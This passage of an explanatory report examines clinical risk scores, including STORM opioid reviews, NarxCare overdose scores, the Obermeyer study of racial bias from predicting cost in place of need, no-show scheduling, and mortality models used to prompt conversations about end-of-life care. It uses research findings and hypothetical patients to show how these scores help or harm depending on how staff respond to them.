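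The true effect may be closer to the weak end of the interval. An odds ratio of 0.94 would require about one death avoided for every 70 extra reviews, which is more plausible. The "very high" label may also have changed care for patients who never had a formal review. Strombotne and colleagues found an average of 0.5 more protective steps per patient, and they mention changes in opioid prescribing as another possible explanation.

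*Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023) looked at 10,685 trial patients on long-term opioid therapy. Under the mandate, their probability of stopping opioids fell by 11.2 percentage points and their probability of dying fell by 3.3 points, so the teams did not reduce deaths by taking more of these patients off opioids.

Among 28,251 veterans newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial, however, the wider mandate raised the odds of death within 90 days (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.06 to 2.87). The odds ratio was 5.87 (interval 1.85 to 18.58) for those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it. This second result is tentative because researchers chose the group after the trial and sorted patients by something that happened during it. Patients whose prescriptions ended may also have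 differed in other ways. Still, both results are consistent with stopping opioids being dangerous for some of the people a score identifies as high-risk, and they make it hard to assume that sending such patients to a team is safe for everyone.

### NarxCare's number at the pharmacy counter

Prescription drug monitoring programs are US state databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. Bamboo Health's NarxCare turns these data into patient scores for prescribers and pharmacists. Its overdose risk score runs from 0 to 999 and rises with dose, overlapping prescriptions, and the number of prescribers and pharmacies (*Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*). Estimates of its reach differ. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of 54 monitoring programs have adopted NarxCare,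 while Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, count statewide integration in more than 20 states.

Bamboo Health presents NarxCare as decision support that helps clinicians evaluate the monitoring data "to make more informed prescribing decisions", according to its website as quoted by Becker's Hospital Review. According to a technical description the company published in September 2023, the overdose score comes from a logistic regression fitted to data on more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who had died of an unintentional overdose, confirmed by autopsy, and 500,000 others with prescriptions for controlled substances. The reported positive predictive value is 75%.

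Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the model from that description. They used California's monitoring data and a national database of insurance claims, and tried more complex models and extra data about patients' neighbourhoods. The positive predictive values of their versions ranged from 1% to 32%.

Wang and colleagues did not test the live score, and they don't claim that NarxCare's output is wrong. They had no overdose deaths to predict, so in the California data they used treatment with a medicine for opioid use disorder, which about 1% of patients had. This measure misses many people who get methadone from specialist clinics. In the claims data they used diagnosis codes for opioid-related harm. Either choice could lower the result. So could something missing from the public description, such as an undisclosed input or a leak of later information into the company's training data, and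 an outsider can't tell which of these is responsible.

The company's data contained about one overdose death for every 100 other patients. If the company calculated the 75% positive predictive value on a sample like that, the value would be lower wherever overdose deaths are rarer. The reported results imply a sensitivity of about 57%. With the same error rates but deaths one-tenth as common, the positive predictive value would be about 23%.

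Other evidence is more favourable but narrower. Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* reports that a 2021 study of nearly 1,500 patients in Ohio and Indiana called the scores a "useful initial screening tool" and found them 86.5% accurate in identifying people at low risk of misuse. This gives some reassurance about low scores, but a patient whose pharmacist sees a high score needs to know how often high scores are correct.

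### Refused prescriptions and the petition

Wang and colleagues describe mounting reports of patients who were refused pain treatment because of a risk flag, especially in marginalized communities. The reports don't show how often this happens or how many refusals were justified. They are plausible, though, because several people can act on the score separately. As Anson points out, a doctor may decide to prescribe for a high-risk patient, but a pharmacy or insurer may still refuse.

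The Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit group, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and order a recall. Lynn Webster, a pain physician and senior fellow there, told Anson that doctors need to know enough about a score's contents to override it. Bamboo Health did not respond to Anson's request for comment, but had previously defended the software as an important tool for finding patients at risk of abusing prescription drugs.

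The FDA rejected the petition within three months as "not within the scope" of the petition process. Inside Health Policy reports that the agency said it can't take enforcement action based on a citizen petition but would investigate the matter. In rejecting the petition, the FDA didn't decide whether NarxCare is a device or whether it is safe. Although the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, Wang and colleagues understand the agency to consider software that gives a risk score for a condition a device. In February 2026 they still described NarxCare as a tool that bypasses review before marketing.

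### One patient, two responses

A hypothetical 58-year-old veteran has bowel cancer that has spread to his spine, and he takes 160 mg of morphine a day. Monitoring data contain his prescriptions but not his diagnoses.

| In the prescription data | What a review could add |
|---|---|
| A high daily dose of morphine | The cancer in his spine; he can walk again since the last increase |
| Five prescribers in two years | Four work at one hospital, and the fifth was his family doctor, who retired |
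| Three pharmacies | The first ran out of morphine twice |
| Lorazepam, a sedative, overlapping with the morphine | He takes it for nausea, and nobody has told him that the two together can slow his breathing |
| Nothing about his mood | He has felt hopeless since March and keeps spare tablets at home |

The first three rows suggest that his risk is lower than it looks in the data, and the last two suggest that it is higher. Someone who dismissed the score because he has cancer would miss the sedative and the spare tablets.

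On a Friday evening he takes his prescription to a pharmacist who doesn't know him. She sees a high NarxCare score, can't reach his oncologist and declines to fill it. NarxCare didn't require her to refuse. She has reason to be careful, since five prescribers can mean that nobody knows the total dose, but she has treated the score as the answer, which is a form of automation bias. His tablets will last only until Sunday, and by Monday he may be vomiting, sweating and in severe pain. If he gets more morphine after some days without it, his old dose could stop his breathing, because his tolerance will have fallen. Michael Barnes, chairman of the group behind the petition, lists illegally made drugs and suicide among the other dangers for patients who can't get their medicines.

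The refusal can also raise his score. Rochelle Odell, a patient with chronic pain whose column appears alongside Anson's article, asks what happens to people who have to search for a pharmacy every month. If this man gets his morphine from a fourth pharmacy, or from an emergency doctor who becomes his sixth prescriber, the next pharmacist will see a worse record, even though his behaviour has an ordinary explanation.

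Now suppose his VHA medical centre uses STORM, which puts his risk at 8%, within the top 5%. The score prompts a palliative care doctor, a pharmacist and a psychologist to discuss his case. They keep the morphine, choose one clinician to write all his opioid prescriptions, and replace the lorazepam with a non-sedating nausea drug. They give him naloxone and show his daughter how to use it. The psychologist asks him about suicide. If the team later wants to lower the morphine dose, it can do so slowly while monitoring his pain.

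That is how the process should work, but in the trial about seven in ten patients in his position had no recorded review within four months. The increase in deaths after a diagnosis of opioid use disorder shows that requiring reviews can also do harm. No study cited here has compared STORM with NarxCare. A clinic could also require a review after a high NarxCare score. A pharmacist who isn't sure could dispense three days' supply, where the law allows it, and phone the oncologist on Monday.

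## Scores for follow-up need

When the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia is well enough to go home, the hospital has to decide whether and how to contact her again. Its software can compute several scores to help with this decision. Staff may describe any of them as showing who "needs follow-up", but the scores predict different events.

### Four predictions behind one phrase

These invented results are for the woman on the day she leaves and, for each prediction, the patient on her ward with the highest score.

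| Prediction | Her result | Highest on the ward | Usual response to a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 18% | A man with heart failure, on his third admission this year | A phone call within days and a check of his medicines |
| Missing the next appointment | 40% | She does | A reminder, a lift or a video visit |
| Cost of care over the next year | 60th percentile | A man who has dialysis three times a week | A care-management programme |
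| Death within six months | 5% | A woman with pancreatic cancer that has spread | A conversation about what she wants |

A hospital that merged these into one list of "high-need" patients would offer some of them the wrong help. The man on dialysis will cost the most, but nurses already see him three times a week, so a care coordinator may add little. A lift to the clinic won't help the woman with cancer decide about more chemotherapy. The woman with pneumonia would rank low on a list sorted by cost, although she is the most likely to miss the visit where a doctor would check that her lungs have cleared.

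### Cost in place of need

The best-documented mistake of this kind came from using cost to measure need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring about 200 million people in the United States each year.

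Outsiders rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had one algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the outcome it was built to predict for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one academic hospital. The software automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th.

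At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes control, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm did not use race, and it accurately predicted its target, total medical spending in the coming year. At the median score, Black patients had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so there was little difference in calibration between the two groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients.

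Suppose two men have the same four conditions, but one costs $9,000 a year and the other costs $7,200 because he can't get time off work to see specialists. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, an accurate model selects only the first man. The second will qualify when he is sicker, perhaps after a hospital stay that the programme could have prevented. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance doesn't explain the gap in spending. The researchers point to problems with transport, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination in the clinic.

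To estimate how this affected the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model probably couldn't achieve that, because it would have to predict the illness counts that the simulation used. When the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each predicted, the effect was smaller but still large. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

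| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable spending here means emergency visits and hospital stays. Care management mostly works by preventing the crises that lead to these, and it increases some other costs, such as primary care. So even a manager who cared only about money had a reason to stop using total spending as the outcome to predict. The model trained on avoidable spending identified more of the costs the programme could reduce, and its top group had 50% more Black patients than that of the model trained on total spending.

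Doctors had a chance to correct the original score, because the software prompted them to consider many patients below the automatic cut-off, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, while picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. The enrolled patients also had no more chronic illness than randomly drawn patients would have had. Some of this reflects eligibility rules, and doctors may have chosen people for reasons that a count of illnesses doesn't capture. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that clinicians will correct a biased list just by reviewing it.

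### What has changed since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training method but predicted an outcome that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into later versions, but no study cited here shows how many more Black patients entered a programme as a result.

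Researchers now have better ways to catch this mistake before launch. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that compares possible outcomes and identifies the least biased. On the cost example it needed 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, so a hospital could run such a check before building a full model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to study the choice of inputs. This choice matters because some inputs, such as last year's specialist bills, help to predict next year's bills but partly measure who could get to a specialist.

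Standard validation might still miss the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that it would have approved cost as a measure, since cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Someone has to ask separately whether use of care means the same thing for everyone.

Counts of chronic conditions are also flawed, because they include only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025), a study of payments to insurers, warns that underdiagnosis in minority groups makes disparities look smaller than they are. A plain count also gives arthritis and kidney failure the same weight. None of these outcomes measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most, because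 benefit is much harder to estimate than need.

### Double-booking or telephoning

The woman with pneumonia has a 40% risk of missing her chest clinic appointment. She has missed two of her last five, and this one is seven weeks away. The clinic could double-book her slot or phone her.

If a patient has a 40% risk of missing her appointment and the clinic books only her, the slot goes unused 40% of the time. If the clinic also books a second patient with the same risk, and the two decide independently, the slot goes unused only 16% of the time, but 36% of the time both turn up and one has to wait. Two patients with a 10% risk would both turn up 81% of the time, so a clinic that wants to double-book efficiently will choose high-risk patients. When a double-booked patient with a 40% risk does attend, there is a 60% chance that the other patient does too.

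In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied appointment scheduling at a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. Advanced scheduling systems minimize a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime by putting patients with a high predicted risk of missing their appointment into double-booked slots or the slots right after them. A high-risk patient who arrives on time waits longer because people with similar records often don't arrive. In schedules built from the clinic's data, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients.

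The researchers removed the gap by designing the schedule to minimize the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, rather than everyone's waiting time. The total cost of the schedule stayed about the same. Versions that ignored race could not achieve both low cost and equal waits. The care-management algorithm had also left race out and was still biased, but having it predict a better outcome removed most of the bias without adding race. Black patients at this clinic did miss more appointments, so the forecasts weren't the source of the unfairness and scheduling needed a different goal.

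MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, Ohio, used Epic's no-show model to identify patients at risk of missing appointments. From January to September 2022, its schedulers telephoned a random selection of these patients. According to Ideastream Public Media (2023), the schedulers offered telehealth or transport to anyone who mentioned an obstacle. The patients already got text messages and other reminders, but Case Western Reserve University (2023), whose researchers helped lead the study, says that access to technology varies widely across Cleveland.

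Attendance improved, especially among Black patients. TechTarget reports that Black patients who received calls had a no-show rate 36% lower, in relative terms, than those who didn't. This could mean a fall from 30% to 19% or from 10% to 6.4%. If the comparison includes only patients who answered, rather than everyone selected for a call, it could overstate the effect of the calls, because people who answer the phone are probably more likely to turn up anyway. The study's lead author, Yasir Tarabichi, said that minority patients were more likely to pick up.

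The largest recent trial, *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), randomized 59,994 patients at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia whom the electronic health record's no-show model had rated as high-risk. All of them got text reminders, and one of the two groups also got an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule.

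| | Texts only | Texts and call |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the appointment | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| Completed the appointment | 75.9% | 77.8% |

The calls prevented one missed visit for about every 59 patients called, which is worthwhile when the calls are automated. Missed visits fell most among the highest-risk quarter of patients, and completed visits rose most among Black patients. In an earlier survey of 186 people who had missed appointments, the most common reason, given by 22%, was not knowing they had an appointment. A reminder is enough for those patients but does less for someone who has no way to get there.

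Even these "high-risk" patients missed only about one appointment in nine. If two of them had been booked into the same slot, both would usually have come, so the label alone would have been a poor reason to double-book.

Several reminders may work better than one, although *Optimizing number and timing of appointment reminders* notes that patients may find them unnecessary or intrusive. In *Nudging New York*, an observational study of 53,149 visits at 11 community clinics in New York, a reminder made little difference overall. Patients were much less likely to miss a visit if they were assigned to a clinician with a regular list of patients. The next strongest predictor was how far ahead the clinic booked the appointment. Neither finding proves causation, but both concern how the clinic organizes its work. A seven-week wait contributes to the woman's 40%, and the clinic could offer her an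 earlier date.

A clinic can double-book or telephone on the basis of the same forecast, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't settle which is better. A clinic that double-books takes the 40% as given and protects the doctor's time. A clinic that phones is trying to change the 40%, so it needs evidence that calls work. It also counts the woman's missed care as a loss, along with the empty slot. Managers can do both, phoning first and double-booking only the slots of patients they couldn't reach, but patients without a working phone would then wait longest.

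### Readmission and circumstances missing from the record

As a measure of need, readmission has some of the same faults as cost. To be readmitted, a patient has to get to a hospital after they or someone else notices that something is wrong. A man who lives alone and dies at home ten days after discharge counts as not readmitted. If a nurse phones a woman on the third day, hears that she can't finish a sentence and sends her back to the hospital, her return is recorded as a readmission, although the call may have saved her life.

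Epic's readmission model ranks patients only moderately well, and a high risk doesn't mean that a follow-up call will help. A man on his third admission for heart failure may be readmitted whatever a nurse tells him, while a woman with an 18% predicted risk who has misunderstood her new tablets might stay well after one call. Phoning only the highest-risk patients can't show whether calls help anyone else. A hospital could find out who benefits by offering calls to a random half of patients across a wide range of risk.

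Accuracy may also be worse for poorer people. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites research in which models that predict psychiatric readmission performed worse in populations of lower socioeconomic status. It adds that developers have no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether a model in use will widen such disparities.

One likely reason for the errors is that much of what keeps a person well at home never enters the record. Nong and Adler-Milstein (2021), in *Socially situated risk*, interviewed 19 administrators from 13 physician organizations in Michigan about care-management programmes run by insurers. The insurers chose patients using scores based on claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals submit. The scores did not include the loss of a carer or a lack of transport, or facts that lower risk, such as a supportive family or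 regular exercise.

The lists arrived quarterly, so the data were also late. Someone could qualify months after a hospital stay, even if doctors had since resolved the problem. One administrator described phoning a supposedly high-need patient and finding him on a golf course. The same administrator said that someone aged almost 100 with one condition and one medicine might need help but wouldn't qualify.

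Some organizations added current data on admissions and discharges. Others let a doctor or care manager override the score, for instance when a patient's spouse had just died. One administrator said that "physician knowledge just surpasses all of the algorithms that we've ever used". These are opinions from people whose staff had to sort through the lists, and the study didn't compare outcomes. Doctors in Obermeyer's study could use what they knew, but the patients they enrolled were no sicker than patients picked at random.

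Both findings can be true. A recent bereavement is like Professor Glotz's broken leg, a specific and clearly relevant fact that the formula doesn't have. A general impression that a patient is "complex" is much less reliable. Doctors also know most about the patients they see often. A man who can't get time off for appointments has few medical bills, and his doctor may hardly know him, so the score could understate his need and the doctor might not know to override it.

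For him, the hospital needs information that doesn't depend on past visits. Before the woman with pneumonia leaves, a nurse could ask how she will get to the chest clinic and who will be at home. If the woman says that her daughter works on weekdays and the journey takes two buses, staff know why she might miss the appointment and could address the cause with a ride or a video visit.

### Predicting death to prompt a conversation

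Hospitals use models that predict death within months mostly to find patients who should have a chance to say what they want while they still can. City of Hope, a cancer centre in southern California, added a 90-day mortality model to its record system in February 2021. *Design, EHR Integration and Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support Workflows* (Roberts, Rossi and Zachariah, 2023) describes four uses of the model, each with a different threshold or audience.

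One alert goes to social workers for patients who have no advance directive, a record of a person's wishes for future care. The team aimed for half of these alerts to be correct. A second alert, with a target of 60%, prompts doctors to arrange a conversation about the goals of care. A third tool places an icon in clinic schedules. The fourth preselects palliative care and social work consultations when a high-risk patient moves to intensive care.

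Over eight months, the social workers' alert had a positive predictive value of 44.1% and a sensitivity of 34% for death within 90 days, which occurred in 9.8% of the patients studied. For every 1,000 hospital stays, that means about 76 flags, 33 of them for patients who died within 90 days. About 65 other patients died in that period without being flagged.

Whether these figures are good depends on what staff do with a flag. A patient who lives another ten years loses little by having recorded her wishes, and may benefit. The harm H of an unneeded conversation is therefore close to zero, and under the threshold formula almost everyone with cancer should have one. Roberts and colleagues agree that these conversations should happen early and often, but they set the threshold higher because social workers had limited time, and the score determines who comes first. Using the same flag to stop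 chemotherapy would be indefensible, since more than half of the flagged patients were still alive 90 days later.

Two larger academic centres had tried similar models. Roberts and colleagues report that a 60-day model at NYU Langone significantly increased recorded advance care planning among at-risk inpatients. The University of Pennsylvania used a 180-day model at eight cancer clinics, where recorded conversations about serious illness increased significantly among all oncology patients, including those the model did not classify as high-risk.

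The wider increase in recorded conversations about future care at Pennsylvania is encouraging, but it makes the score's contribution harder to judge. Clinicians may have got into the habit of raising the subject, or of writing down conversations they were already having. In Parikh's experiment with written cases, a more accurate forecast hardly changed oncologists' willingness to discuss future care. A prompt before a visit may therefore matter more than the accuracy of the score behind it. The increase also doesn't show that patients received the care they wanted, since a recorded conversation can be a poor one.

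The serious objection to these scores is that they could keep patients from being offered treatment. A surgeon who sees the icon might think of the patient as dying and never mention an operation. If the patient then dies, the forecast may have been self-fulfilling. The risk is greater when the icon stays in a chart that many people read, because most of them will not have spoken to the patient about it.

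Leaving out the score doesn't remove this danger, since doctors form pessimistic views without software too, and a patient whom nobody asks may get treatment she would have refused. But the design can reduce the danger. City of Hope attaches the consultation to the order for intensive care, so the patient gets both the care and the conversation. Its alert also prompts doctors to estimate the likelihood of death within 90 days, so they can disagree with the score. The team excluded patients who had recently had a bone marrow transplant, because specialists expected their unusual blood results to inflate the score. A silent test confirmed that the model performed worse for them.

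To find out whether a programme has closed off options, a hospital has to record what each patient wanted and compare that with the care she received. Treatment counts alone can't show this. Suppose chemotherapy in the last weeks of life falls from 30 to 20 of every 100 patients after a hospital introduces the score. The programme worked as intended if ten patients said they would rather be at home, but it did harm if their doctors stopped offering chemotherapy. The counts would be the same in either case.

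It also has to decide what to tell her about the prediction. Walsh, McKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Risky business*, searched for research on how clinicians communicate the results of predictive models to patients and found only ten studies that met their criteria. Half concerned the risk of heart disease or stroke, and only one measured clinical outcomes at six and twelve months. A doctor can start the conversation by asking the woman with pancreatic cancer what she understands about her illness and how much more she wants to know, without giving her a number.
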